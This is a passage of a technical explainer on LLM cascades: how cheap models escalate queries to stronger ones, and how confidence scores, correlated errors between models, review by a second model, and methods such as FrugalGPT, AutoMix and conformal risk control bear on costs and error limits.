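On MMLU, which the training didn't include, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy jumped from 54% to 77%, and the experiment doesn't establish why. Cacioli offers three possible explanations, including a change in the format of the replies. The control is of little help because only 66 of its 498 replies contained an answer that the software could extract.

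Cacioli describes the result as a compression of agreement between samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. That figure is misleading for a cascade because agreement was measured by how many samples match the reference answer. A cascade in use has no reference answer and can count only how many samples match each other. The experiment is better understood as training on correctness labels, much like Self-REF.

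### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is useful as a checker if it gets right what the first one got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

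Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so using a better checker from another provider doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Suppose a checker answers the question itself and accepts the cheap model's answer only if the two match. If the checker is also wrong on half of the cheap model's errors, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30% of the wrong answers. If it instead picked at random among three wrong options in those cases, it would accept 17%.

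Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. Models better than the judge scored too low. A weak checker in a cascade would therefore reject many correct answers as well as accept mistakes it shares with the model it checks.

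The most confident errors may be the hardest for a second model to catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the 12 most confident errors that Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, made on each of seven datasets. Three language-model judges graded the same items, and 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's error, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, a decision model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

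A cascade accepts these confident errors, and sending them to one of the judges would seldom have corrected them. Adding more expensive judges from the same three companies never raised a cascade that started with Jev more than 1.7 points above the best single judge at either price level, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. Some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion, though. Where several people had graded the items, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the graders disagreed about.

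### One reviewer from each company

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports a more favourable result for using a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

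GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces where no call failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a stronger one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

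The data have more serious problems:

- The records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. In one run of a related condition, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run and treats the other Claude records as unverified.
- The planted errors were described in Korean, and software matched the findings to them partly by keywords. Twenty of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the software may have missed errors that Claude found.
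- GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. Its findings show no sign that it saw the list of errors, but this doesn't rule it out.
- The comparison used the run in which Claude found the most errors, 56, while its other two runs found 37 and 29. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% and Claude pairs 30% to 43%.

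The test also doesn't show how often a reviewer would reject good work, because every piece contained errors. Only about three in ten findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real defects. A cascade that escalated whenever a reviewer reported a defect could escalate almost everything.

### Votes among cheap models

Agreement-based cascading replaces self-evaluation with agreement among several different cheap models. If enough of them give the same answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, it escalates the query. The method works with closed models and needs no confidence scores, but it depends heavily on how often the models make the same mistakes.

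Two cheap models that are each right on 80% of queries would both be wrong on 4% of queries if their errors were independent. With three equally likely wrong options, they would agree on a wrong answer for 1.3% of queries. If they were both wrong on 10% of queries and chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm, the system would accept a wrong answer on 6% of queries, between four and five times as many. It would also accept 76% of all answers instead of 65%, so escalation would cost less but errors would increase.

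Open-ended questions have more possible wrong answers, so models are less likely to agree on one by chance. An engineer can use a calibration set to measure how often models make the same errors before paying for the extra ones.

### What each remedy has to save

Extra work on every query pays for itself through escalations alone if

fall in the escalation rate ≥ extra cost per query ÷ cost of a strong call

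The table applies this to two pairs of models from earlier sections. Haiku costs 17% as much as Opus per grading decision, and gpt-6-luna costs 1% as much as gpt-6-astra. The entries assume that accuracy stays the same.

| Remedy | Extra work per query | Required fall, Haiku and Opus | Required fall, luna and astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence token | One token | About 0 | About 0 |
| Second cheap model that must agree | 1 cheap answer | 17 points | 1 point |
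| Written analysis before the confidence | Up to 1.7 cheap answers | 30 points | 1.7 points |
| Three cheap models that vote | 2 cheap answers | 35 points | 2 points |
| Agreement among ten samples | 9 cheap answers | Impossible | 9 points |

In the Brier-reward experiment, the model wrote an analysis and produced 249 tokens per HotpotQA question instead of 92. Without the analysis, the trained model wrote only 113 tokens, but its ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.03. The shorter output is a better trade-off for most cascades.

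The Claude grading cascade escalated only 7% of decisions, so eliminating every escalation would cover just 40% of the cost of an extra Haiku call on each decision. The GPT cascade escalated 47%, and its small model cost roughly 4% as much as its large one, so an extra call to a small model would pay for itself if it cut escalations by about 4 percentage points.

Having the strong model check every answer is much harder to justify. As with P(True), a one-word verdict on a 300-token answer costs about a third as much as writing the answer, so the escalation rate would have to fall by 33 percentage points to break even.

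A remedy that saves no escalations can still be worthwhile if it catches enough errors. If a wrong grade costs a dollar, an extra Haiku call on every decision is worth its price when it prevents at least 1.64 wrong grades per thousand decisions.

Training has a fixed cost instead. Suppose labels and training cost 1,000 dollars, and the better score lowers the rate of escalation to a model priced like Opus by 10 percentage points. Each query then saves about 0.095 cents on average, so training pays for itself after about 1.05 million queries. If the queries change before then, the engineer may have to train again, since the Llama cascade with Self-REF needed an escalation rate 31 points higher when its training questions came from a different dataset.

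## How are thresholds set when several models each have their own?

A cascade of three or more models has several thresholds, and the best value of each depends on the others. Raising the first threshold sends more queries to the second model. It also makes the second model's average query easier, because the first model was more confident about the added queries than about those it was already passing on.

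Suppose the 1,000-query example also includes a middle model. The cheap model's accurate scores are 0.95 for easy queries, 0.75 for medium and 0.40 for hard. The middle model answers 97% of easy queries correctly, 88% of medium and 55% of hard.

| First threshold | Queries that reach the middle model | Its accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 200 hard | 55% |
| 0.80 | 300 medium, 200 hard | 75% |
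| 0.97 | All 1,000 | 86% |

An engineer who tested the middle model on all the queries would expect it to be right 86% of the time, but it would be right on only 55% of the queries it receives when the first threshold is 0.70. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call this effect adverse selection in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*.

Later thresholds affect earlier ones too. The two-model cost rule still holds at the first threshold if q and g cover everything that happens after escalation. Suppose the middle model costs 0.5 cents per call, the strong model costs 2 cents, and a wrong answer again costs 20 cents. Suppose also that the strong model would get a medium query right 90% of the time. If the middle model's answer passes its threshold, escalating from the cheap model costs 0.5 cents and gives an 88% chance of a right answer, so the first threshold should be 0.88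 − 0.5/20 = 0.855. If the middle model's answer fails its threshold, escalating costs 2.5 cents and gives a 90% chance, so the first threshold should be 0.90 − 2.5/20 = 0.775. The cascade should therefore escalate a cheap-model answer that is 80% likely to be right in the first case and keep it in the second.

Engineers therefore have to choose the thresholds together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 40 candidate values for each threshold, a two-model cascade has 40 settings, a three-model cascade 1,600 and a five-model cascade 2.56 million.

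### FrugalGPT: order and thresholds together

In FrugalGPT, the user sets a budget for the average cost per query. The method then searches for both the order of the models and the thresholds that give the most accurate cascade within that budget.

A separate model produces the scores, so they are not self-evaluations. For each language model, Chen and colleagues trained a version of DistilBERT, a text model with 67 million parameters, to read a query and an answer and predict whether the answer was correct. Running this scorer takes very little compute, but training it requires labelled answers from every language model. The experiments used half of each dataset to build the cascade.

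Chen and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard even with perfect scorers, which puts it in a class of problems with no known fast method for every case. Their approximation has three steps:

1. For each pair of models, measure how often the second is right when the first is wrong.
2. Consider only orders in which each model is followed by one of the three that would correct most of its errors. With 14 models, this leaves at most 126 orders of three models instead of 2,184.
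3. For each remaining order, divide the possible thresholds into a coarse grid, approximate the accuracy inside each cell by a quadratic function, and take the best point.

In one dataset, the task was to tell from news headlines about gold which way the price was moving. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the search chose GPT-J (a small open model) first, then J1-L (a small commercial one), then GPT-4. The thresholds were 0.96 for GPT-J and 0.37 for J1-L. The lower second threshold fits the cost rule, since a rejected J1-L answer led to GPT-4, while a rejected GPT-J answer led only to another small model. But each model had its own scorer, so the two thresholds may not be on the same scale. About 34% of queries reached J1-L and 17% reached GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

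Across five datasets, FrugalGPT matched the best single model's accuracy and cost 52% to 98% less. Those figures are based on prices and models from March 2023. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on two of the datasets with models from 2024, the savings were still above 90%.

A simpler cascade, also tested on the headlines, accepted GPT-J's answer if its average log-probability was high enough and otherwise called GPT-4. It matched GPT-4 at 60% lower cost, while FrugalGPT did so at more than 90% lower cost. FrugalGPT added a trained scorer and a third model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the third model contributed.

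### AutoMix: self-verification as a noisy observation

*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the trained scorer with self-verification. Each task came with a text, such as a story, a research paper or a dialogue. The small model answered a question about the text, then checked its answer against the text several times. The score was the share of checks that judged the answer correct. In one example, Llama 2 13B answered that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong drank tea in 1990, then rejected this answer because the text didn't mention it.

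One version of AutoMix compares this score with a threshold. The other treats the score as unreliable evidence about the query and uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to choose what to do next.

In a Markov decision process, a decision-maker sees the current state of a system and chooses an action, which brings a reward and may change the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the decision-maker doesn't see the state, only an observation that is more likely in some states than in others. The decision-maker keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, updates it after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under it.

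In AutoMix, the state consists of the model currently in use and how well each model would do on the query. The observation is the share of "correct" verdicts. The system can return the current answer or call any larger model. Its reward is performance minus λ times cost, where the user chooses λ.

A simplified example has two models and three kinds of query. Both models get easy queries right, only the strong model gets hard ones right, and neither can solve the rest. The system initially assigns the three kinds equal probability. The table shows how often the verdicts in the training data were mostly negative, mixed or mostly positive for each kind.

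| Verdicts | Easy | Hard | Unsolvable | Chance that the query is hard | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "incorrect" | 10% | 30% | 80% | 25% | Return |
| Mixed | 30% | 50% | 15% | 53% | Escalate |
| Mostly "correct" | 60% | 20% | 5% | 24% | Return |

The first chance is 30 ÷ (10 + 30 + 80) = 25%. Escalation improves the answer only if the query is hard, so if the second call costs 0.3 times the value of a right answer, the system should escalate only when the chance of a hard query exceeds 30%. It therefore escalates answers with mixed verdicts and returns those with mostly negative ones, which no single acceptance threshold could do. An answer returned with mostly negative verdicts is probably wrong, but the strong model would probably have got it wrong too. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this behaviour on questions about research papers, where the questions on which Mistral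 7B scored lowest tended to be ones that GPT-4 couldn't answer either.

They paired Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on five datasets. Their measure was the performance gained per unit of extra cost, compared with always using GPT-4. These are the averages over the 15 combinations:

| Method | Average improvement in gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|
| FrugalGPT's scorer with two models | 14% |
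| AutoMix with a threshold | 57% |
| AutoMix with the POMDP | 59% |

The POMDP added only about 2 points to the plain threshold on average. It did better in 12 combinations, tied in one and did worse in two, although the paper describes it as consistently matching or exceeding the threshold. Most of AutoMix's advantage over FrugalGPT must therefore come from self-verification. Aggarwal and colleagues exclude questions that have no text to check answers against, so that advantage may not carry over to them. The results come from models that are long out of date. They also depend on the assumption that GPT-4 costs 60 to 200 times as much as the small model, and on counting all the repeated checks together as one small-model call.

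The POMDP is more useful with three models, because it can skip one. Aggarwal and colleagues compared a POMDP routing among Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 with two AutoMix systems joined end to end. The joined version did worse at every cost level, because it couldn't send a query straight from the smallest model to GPT-4, and using the middle model always added the cost of that model's checks.

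### Modelling the scores together

Zellinger and Thomson keep ordinary thresholds but describe all the scores with a three-part formula, so that an optimizer can adjust the thresholds smoothly instead of trying combinations.

The first part calibrates each model's score by logistic regression. Raw probabilities often cluster near 1, so Zellinger and Thomson first replace a high probability p with log(1/(1 − p)). This turns 0.98 and 0.99 into 3.9 and 4.6, which are farther apart. The transformation lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 28% on average.

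The second part describes how each model's calibrated scores are distributed, with separate spikes at the lowest and highest values. The spikes matter because GPT-4o mini, for example, gave 46% of its MMLU answers a raw confidence of exactly 1.

The third part links the scores of neighbouring models with a copula, a function that turns two separate distributions into a joint one. If u and v are the shares of all queries that two thresholds would reject, the share that both would reject is

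C(u, v) = exp(−[(log 1/u)^θ + (log 1/v)^θ]^(1/θ))

Here θ = 1/(1 − τ), where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, a measure of how similarly the two models' scores rank the queries. Suppose each threshold rejects half of all queries. If the scores were unrelated, τ would be 0 and both models would reject the same 25% of queries. With τ at 0.5, θ is 2 and that overlap rises to 37.5%, so a third model would receive 50% more queries than an engineer who ignored the correlation would expect.

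For longer cascades, Zellinger and Thomson assume that each model's score depends on earlier scores only through the one just before it. This holds approximately for cascades of Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and less well for cascades that mix model families. The assumption lets them calculate a cascade's accuracy and expected cost for any set of thresholds. They then choose the thresholds that minimize the error rate plus λ times the expected cost.

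They judged the resulting thresholds by the area under a plot of error rate against cost. For cascades of at least three models, the area was 4.3% smaller than with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier trials to decide which thresholds to try next, and 2.0% smaller than with a grid search. With 30 or fewer training examples, the advantage over Bayesian optimization grew to 10.2%, so the assumed formula helps most when labelled queries are scarce.

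The absolute differences are small. Over all 26 cascades that the five Llama models can form, the average area fell from 0.312 with grid search to 0.309. Zellinger and Thomson also stress that grid search becomes impractically slow for long cascades. A search that discards hopeless combinations early can avoid much of this delay. With such a search, Bouchard found the exact best thresholds for five-model cascades on about 500 to 1,000 calibration queries. Adding the fifth model to a finished four-model search typically took between 0.2 seconds and about two minutes, depending on the benchmark.

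### A second threshold for declining to answer

Zellinger and colleagues extended this method to cascades that may decline to answer. Each model except the last gets a second, lower threshold. The system returns an answer if its score is above the upper threshold, passes the query to the next model if the score is between the two, and declines to answer if the score is below the lower one. The last model has only a threshold for declining, so a cascade of k models has 2k − 1 thresholds.

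Whether the cheap model should decline a query instead of escalating it depends on how well the strong model does on the queries the cheap model answers worst. Suppose that declining costs the operator 8 cents, escalating costs 2 cents and a wrong answer costs 20 cents. If the strong model answers correctly with probability q, escalation costs 2 + (1 − q) × 20 cents on average, so declining is cheaper when q is below 0.70. If q were 0.90 for every query, escalation would cost 4 cents on average and the cheap model should never decline. A separate threshold for declining is useful only if the queries with the lowest scores are also hard for the strong model.

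Zellinger and colleagues had the largest model in each family decline a fixed share of queries, then tried to predict those refusals from the smaller models' scores. In their example, the large model declines 30% of queries. If the smaller models can catch a fifth of these refusals before the large model runs, and four out of five of their early refusals are correct, they decline 7.5% of all queries. The overall refusal rate rises from 30% to 31.5%, and the cost falls by about 6.75% if each early refusal costs a tenth of a full run.

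Across 16 two-model cascades on six benchmarks, early declining cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, compared with cascades in which only the last model could decline. The share of declined queries rose by 4.1 percentage points, and some of the errors disappeared because the cascade answered fewer queries. A combined loss that penalizes errors, cost and refusals fell by 2.2%, though it rose by 2.0% on TriviaQA. The largest improvements came where cost mattered and refusals carried little penalty.

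### Equal returns at every threshold

None of these methods explains what the best thresholds have in common. Bouchard derived a condition that they must satisfy. Consider the queries that reach a model and score exactly at its threshold. Escalating them brings some expected gain in accuracy and some expected further cost, counting every later model they might reach. At the best thresholds for a given budget,

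expected gain in accuracy ÷ expected further cost = λ

where λ is the same at every threshold.

If one threshold adds more right answers for each cent spent than another, shifting spending toward it improves the cascade at no extra cost. Suppose that escalating a borderline query from the first model adds 0.04 right answers on average and costs 0.5 cents, while escalating one from the second model adds 0.06 and costs 2 cents. The first threshold then adds 0.08 right answers for each cent spent, and the second adds 0.03. Escalating four more queries from the first model costs 2 cents and adds 0.16 right answers. Escalating one fewer from the second saves 2 cents and loses 0.06, so the cascade gains 0.10 right answers at the same total cost. The borderline queries change as the thresholds move, and the best setting is where shifting spending in either direction no longer helps.

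With two models, the condition becomes (q − p) ÷ g = λ, which is the cost rule if λ is 1/L. Several combinations of thresholds can satisfy the condition, so one that does may not be the best. The condition also doesn't apply when it is best to always escalate, or never escalate, from some model.

Bouchard turned the condition into a search method. It estimates the ratio at each threshold from up to 100 calibration queries with scores near it, then shifts escalations towards the threshold with the higher ratio. It keeps only changes that raise accuracy on the calibration set, or lower cost without losing accuracy. On new queries, its average accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of that of an exhaustive search in all 20 comparisons. For cascades of up to four models, it took about a quarter of the time of the exhaustive search on three benchmarks, but longer on the other two.

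### Why a score can predict errors and still gain little

Escalating the right queries should beat escalating the same number at random. Bouchard's identity measures by how much, averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%. For two models,

average gain = a(1 − a)(A₁ − ½) − b(1 − b)(A₂ − ½)

where

- a is the cheap model's accuracy
- b is the strong model's accuracy
- A₁ is the AUROC of the cheap model's score for whether the cheap answer is right
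- A₂ is the AUROC of that same score for whether the strong model's answer is right

The second term is easy to overlook because A₂ measures how well the cheap model's score predicts the strong model's errors. If the cheap model has 60% accuracy, the strong one has 80%, and A₁ is 0.80, the first term is 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072.

| A₂ | Second term | Average gain over random escalation |
|---|---|---|
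| 0.50 | 0 | 7.2 points |
| 0.80 | 0.048 | 2.4 points |
| 0.95 | 0.072 | 0 |

When A₂ is 0.50, a low score means the cheap model is probably wrong but has no bearing on whether the strong model is right. When A₂ is 0.95, the queries with the lowest scores are mostly ones that both models get wrong. The cascade escalates those queries first and pays for a second wrong answer from the strong model. In Li's clinical-trial experiment, an extreme case, escalating more than a fifth of the small model's least confident answers did worse than escalating at random.

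A score that mainly reflects how hard a query is for every model will therefore have a high AUROC but add little to a cascade. It can still help a system that declines early, because declining early depends on predicting the strong model's failures.

In a longer cascade, b and A₂ refer to the final answer the later models would return. The calculation then covers only the queries that reach the threshold, and the result is multiplied by their share of all queries. The identity compares cascades with equal escalation rates, but their costs may differ. It also gives an average over all escalation rates, which doesn't determine the gain at any one threshold.

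### Do more than two models help?

Bouchard's main experiment tested how many models a cascade should have. The eight models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and the benchmarks were MMLU, TriviaQA, MATH, SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench (programming). Of the nine scores, five came directly from token probabilities, two predicted whether the current model was right, and two predicted how much the next model would improve on it.

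For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used an exhaustive search on half of the queries to choose the models and thresholds, then measured accuracy on the other half. Bouchard ran the search separately with limits of one to five models and repeated the whole procedure with 50 random splits of the data.

Two-model cascades gained 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best affordable single model, partly by spending more. A single model often leaves much of the budget unused because the next better one is too expensive. With one of the token-probability scores, the cascades' extra spending came to 35% to 60% of the budget. Escalating queries at random would also have used that money, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the scores alone.

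Allowing more than two models brought no average improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. The table shows results for a score based on how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one token at each step.

| Benchmark | Gain from a second model (points) | Gain from allowing a third (points) | Budgets where the search chose three models | Queries that reached the third model |
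|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | −0.05 | 82% | 7.5% |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 0.05 | 89% | 4.6% |
| MATH | 2.80 | −0.08 | 43% | 4.2% |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | −0.10 | 33% | 3.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | −0.03 | 8% | 0.1% |

On MMLU and TriviaQA, the search usually chose three models because they did slightly better on the calibration queries, but that advantage mostly disappeared on new queries. Overfitting can hurt accuracy more when the score is flexible. With a score trained on embeddings to predict the benefit of escalation, allowing five models instead of two lowered accuracy on SimpleQA by 4.5 points.

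Overfitting doesn't fully explain why the third model helps so little. When Bouchard chose and tested the thresholds on the same queries, so that overfitting couldn't hurt, the third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget. Changing the spacing between the models' prices also made little difference.

Thresholds chosen on the calibration queries also led to overspending on new queries. With the same token-probability score, the two-model cascades exceeded 26% to 50% of the budgets, although the average excess was only 1% to 5%. Thresholds chosen to limit wrong answers can likewise exceed that limit on new queries, so some methods give each model a share of the allowed risk with a statistical margin.

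These results weaken the case for tuning long cascades. Zellinger and Thomson's method has its clearest advantage with three or more models, where Bouchard finds little to gain. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their three-model cascades with the best possible pair. Bouchard's experiment covers only cascades that follow a fixed order, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from skipping models as AutoMix does. It also used only one pool of models, most of them much weaker than those of late 2026.

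### What would make a third model worthwhile?

Better scores might change whether adding a third model helps. In Bouchard's two-model cascades, the first model's real scores had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80. Bouchard therefore simulated scores by starting from the known right and wrong answers and adding noise until the AUROC reached a chosen level. Allowing a third model lowered accuracy on every benchmark at AUROCs of 0.5 and 0.6, but raised it on four of the five at 0.9.

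In this first simulation, each score depended directly only on whether its own model was right. Bouchard then made each score also depend on the query's difficulty, measured by how many of the other seven models got it wrong, and adjusted the noise to keep the AUROC at 0.9. In the table, A₂ is the AUROC of the first model's score for the answer that the later models would return.

| Benchmark | Third model's gain, own correctness only (points) | Third model's gain, mostly difficulty (points) | A₂, own correctness only | A₂, mostly difficulty |
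|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.81 | −0.15 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| TriviaQA | 1.07 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| MATH | 0.44 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SimpleQA | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The scores in both simulations were equally good at detecting the current model's errors, but the third model helped only when those scores did little to predict the later models' errors. Shared difficulty also makes the second threshold less effective, because nearly all the queries that reach the second model are then hard, so its scores vary less and separate right answers from wrong ones less well. Even under the favourable assumption, the third model added about one point at most, while the second added several.

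Bouchard's nine real scores include neither self-verification nor verbalized confidence. The study left out scores that need extra calls, because these add to the cost that a cascade is meant to reduce. That reason doesn't apply to confidence that the model states along with its answer. For DeepSeek Flash on trivia questions, such confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, although that figure was calculated from a sample with nine errors. Whether a score like this would justify a third model also depends on A₂. An engineer can measure A₂ on any calibration set that has both models' answers, by checking how well the cheap model's score predicts whether the stronger model is right.

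## Can a threshold guarantee a limit on accepted errors?

A threshold that keeps the error rate within a limit on the calibration set may not do so on new queries. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a cascade whose first model, Laya, was meant to be wrong on at most 10% of the answers it accepted. At the chosen threshold, Laya was wrong on 9.2% of accepted answers in the calibration data and 14.0% in new data. Statistical methods can add a margin to allow for such increases and prove that the limit holds, provided the new queries resemble those in the calibration set.

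### Two limits with different denominators

An engineer can limit the error rate among accepted answers, or the accepted-error risk, which counts accepted errors among all queries. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give an example in which a model accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is 20%, and the accepted-error risk is 2%. In general,

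accepted-error risk = share of queries accepted × error rate among accepted answers

Here, one in five accepted answers is wrong even with a 2% limit on accepted-error risk. Someone who has just received an accepted answer would care more about the 20% error rate than the 2% limit.

Neither limit covers the answers of a final model that has no threshold. If the accepted-error risk is 5% and the cascade escalates 40% of queries to a final model that gets 20% of them wrong, users receive wrong answers to 5% + 8% = 13% of their queries.

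### Conformal risk control

Accepted-error risk is the easier of the two to limit. With n labelled queries in the calibration set, conformal risk control picks the most permissive threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 199 calibration queries and a limit of 5%, the threshold may accept at most 9 wrong answers, because (9 + 1) ÷ 200 = 0.05. The calculation includes the next query and counts it as an accepted error. A limit of 1% therefore needs at least 99 calibration queries, even if the threshold accepts no wrong answers among them.

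The guarantee assumes that new queries are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every order in which the queries could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Put the new query together with the 199 old ones, and find the most permissive threshold that accepts at most 10 wrong answers among all 200.
2. The threshold chosen from the 199 is at least as strict, since it accepts at most 9 errors among them and so at most 10 among the 200.
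3. Each of the 200 queries is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new one is an accepted error is at most 10/200, or 5%.

The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the scores, but it does require that lowering the threshold never reduces the number of accepted errors. This is always true for a single model. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves the result for any bounded loss that changes in only one direction as the threshold is lowered, and shows that the guarantee can fail badly without this property.

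The 5% is an average over both calibration sets and new queries. If no two answers have the same score, about 46% of calibration sets of this size would produce a threshold with a true risk above 5%, and about 10% would produce one with a true risk above 7%. An engineer who has only one calibration set may want a stronger guarantee.

### Limiting errors among accepted answers

The error rate among accepted answers can go up or down as the threshold falls, because each additional accepted answer raises the rate if it is wrong and lowers it if it is correct. In the five-answer example from the beginning, the error rate is 0% at a threshold of 0.82, 33% at 0.75, 25% at 0.65 and 40% at 0.50.

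A search for the most permissive threshold that meets the limit can therefore choose one whose measured error rate is low only by chance. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case with 25 calibration answers and a limit of 20% in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. A published search rule that already included a small safety margin gave an error rate of 20.8%. The excess is small, but they calculated it exactly, so it can't be sampling noise.

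The usual solution is to test thresholds one at a time, from strict to permissive. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used this approach in *Trust or Escalate* for language models that judge which of two replies people would prefer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Deferral to Learning* that the approach relies on an exact binomial upper bound, which is the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the observed errors. In its standard form, the search stops at the first threshold where the bound exceeds the limit.

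Suppose the limit is 10% and the engineer wants 90% confidence:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 7.4% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% | 8.7% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 120 | 9 | 7.5% | 11.6% | Fail |

The engineer uses a threshold of 0.85. The observed error rate at 0.80 is also below 10%, but 120 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%. Testing several thresholds doesn't reduce the confidence, because the engineer can end up with a bad threshold, one whose true error rate is above 10%, only if the first bad one tested passes, and that happens at most 10% of the time.

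A bound of this kind would have revealed the problem with Laya. On the calibration data, the upper bound at the chosen threshold was 11.6%, above the 10% limit.

A search that stops at the first failure may end at a very strict threshold only because that threshold accepts too few answers to pass. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted answers to meet this limit. *I-CALM* (2026) therefore starts the search from several thresholds and divides the allowed chance of a mistake among them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tests every threshold on its list and applies a stricter standard to each one.

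Each model in a cascade needs its own test on the queries that reach it. If each model's accepted answers meet the error limit, all the accepted answers together meet it too, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of the models' rates. Jung and colleagues tested a cascade that included models as small as Mistral-7B on a set of comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people. They guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons. The guarantee limits disagreement with human judges, who may be wrong.

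Other methods give up some certainty to accept more answers. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, prove their limit only for very large calibration sets. With a target of 15%, their average error rates were 14.3% on questions about conversations and 13.8% on medical exam questions, and they kept 46% and 59% of the answers. A method with a strict bound kept 6 to 7 percentage points fewer. For a finite list of m thresholds and n calibration queries, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the average loss exceeds its target by at most an amount of order √(log m ÷ n). Halving this bound takes about four times as many calibration queries. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases its limit on stability, which is roughly how little the result changes when one query is removed from the data.

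### When no useful threshold can pass

A guarantee can hold for a poor score, but the cascade then accepts few answers. Suppose the cheap model is right on 60% of queries and the calibration set is very large. The table shows the largest share of queries that the cascade can accept from it:

| Score | Accepted errors at most 5% of all queries | Errors at most 5% of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
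| Ranks every correct answer above every wrong one | 65% | 63% |
| Is unrelated to correctness | 12.5% | None |

With the useless score, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong at every threshold. The cascade can still keep accepted errors to 5% of all queries by accepting only an eighth of the answers.

Even a perfect score can't avoid some escalation. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share of queries that a system must turn away:

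minimum share = (overall error rate − limit) ÷ (1 − limit)

In the example, the cascade must turn away at least (0.40 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or 37%, of inputs, so it can accept at most 63%. A model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in news text, so limiting errors to 10% of accepted answers means turning away at least 15.6% of inputs. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an error rate of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%. An engineer can do this calculation before choosing a score or running any test.

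Kotte tested 716 combinations of settings, using six open models and eight datasets. At strict limits, only 51 to 80 of them (7% to 11%) had a threshold that passed, depending on the statistical bound. Most models made too many mistakes to meet the limit.

Ranking quality alone doesn't predict how many answers a system can keep. Wang and colleagues set a 20% limit on accepted errors and tested four Qwen models on multiple-choice commonsense questions and on trivia. The models' scores ranked answers about equally well on both, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.85. The best certified method kept 61% to 78% of the commonsense answers but only 0.4% to 39% of the trivia answers. Accepting nearly all the commonsense answers would have met the limit, whereas on trivia even an uncertified search had to reject 36% to 65% of the answers. Testing thresholds directly kept more answers than their new method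 in 51 of 60 comparisons, though the two approaches prove somewhat different guarantees.

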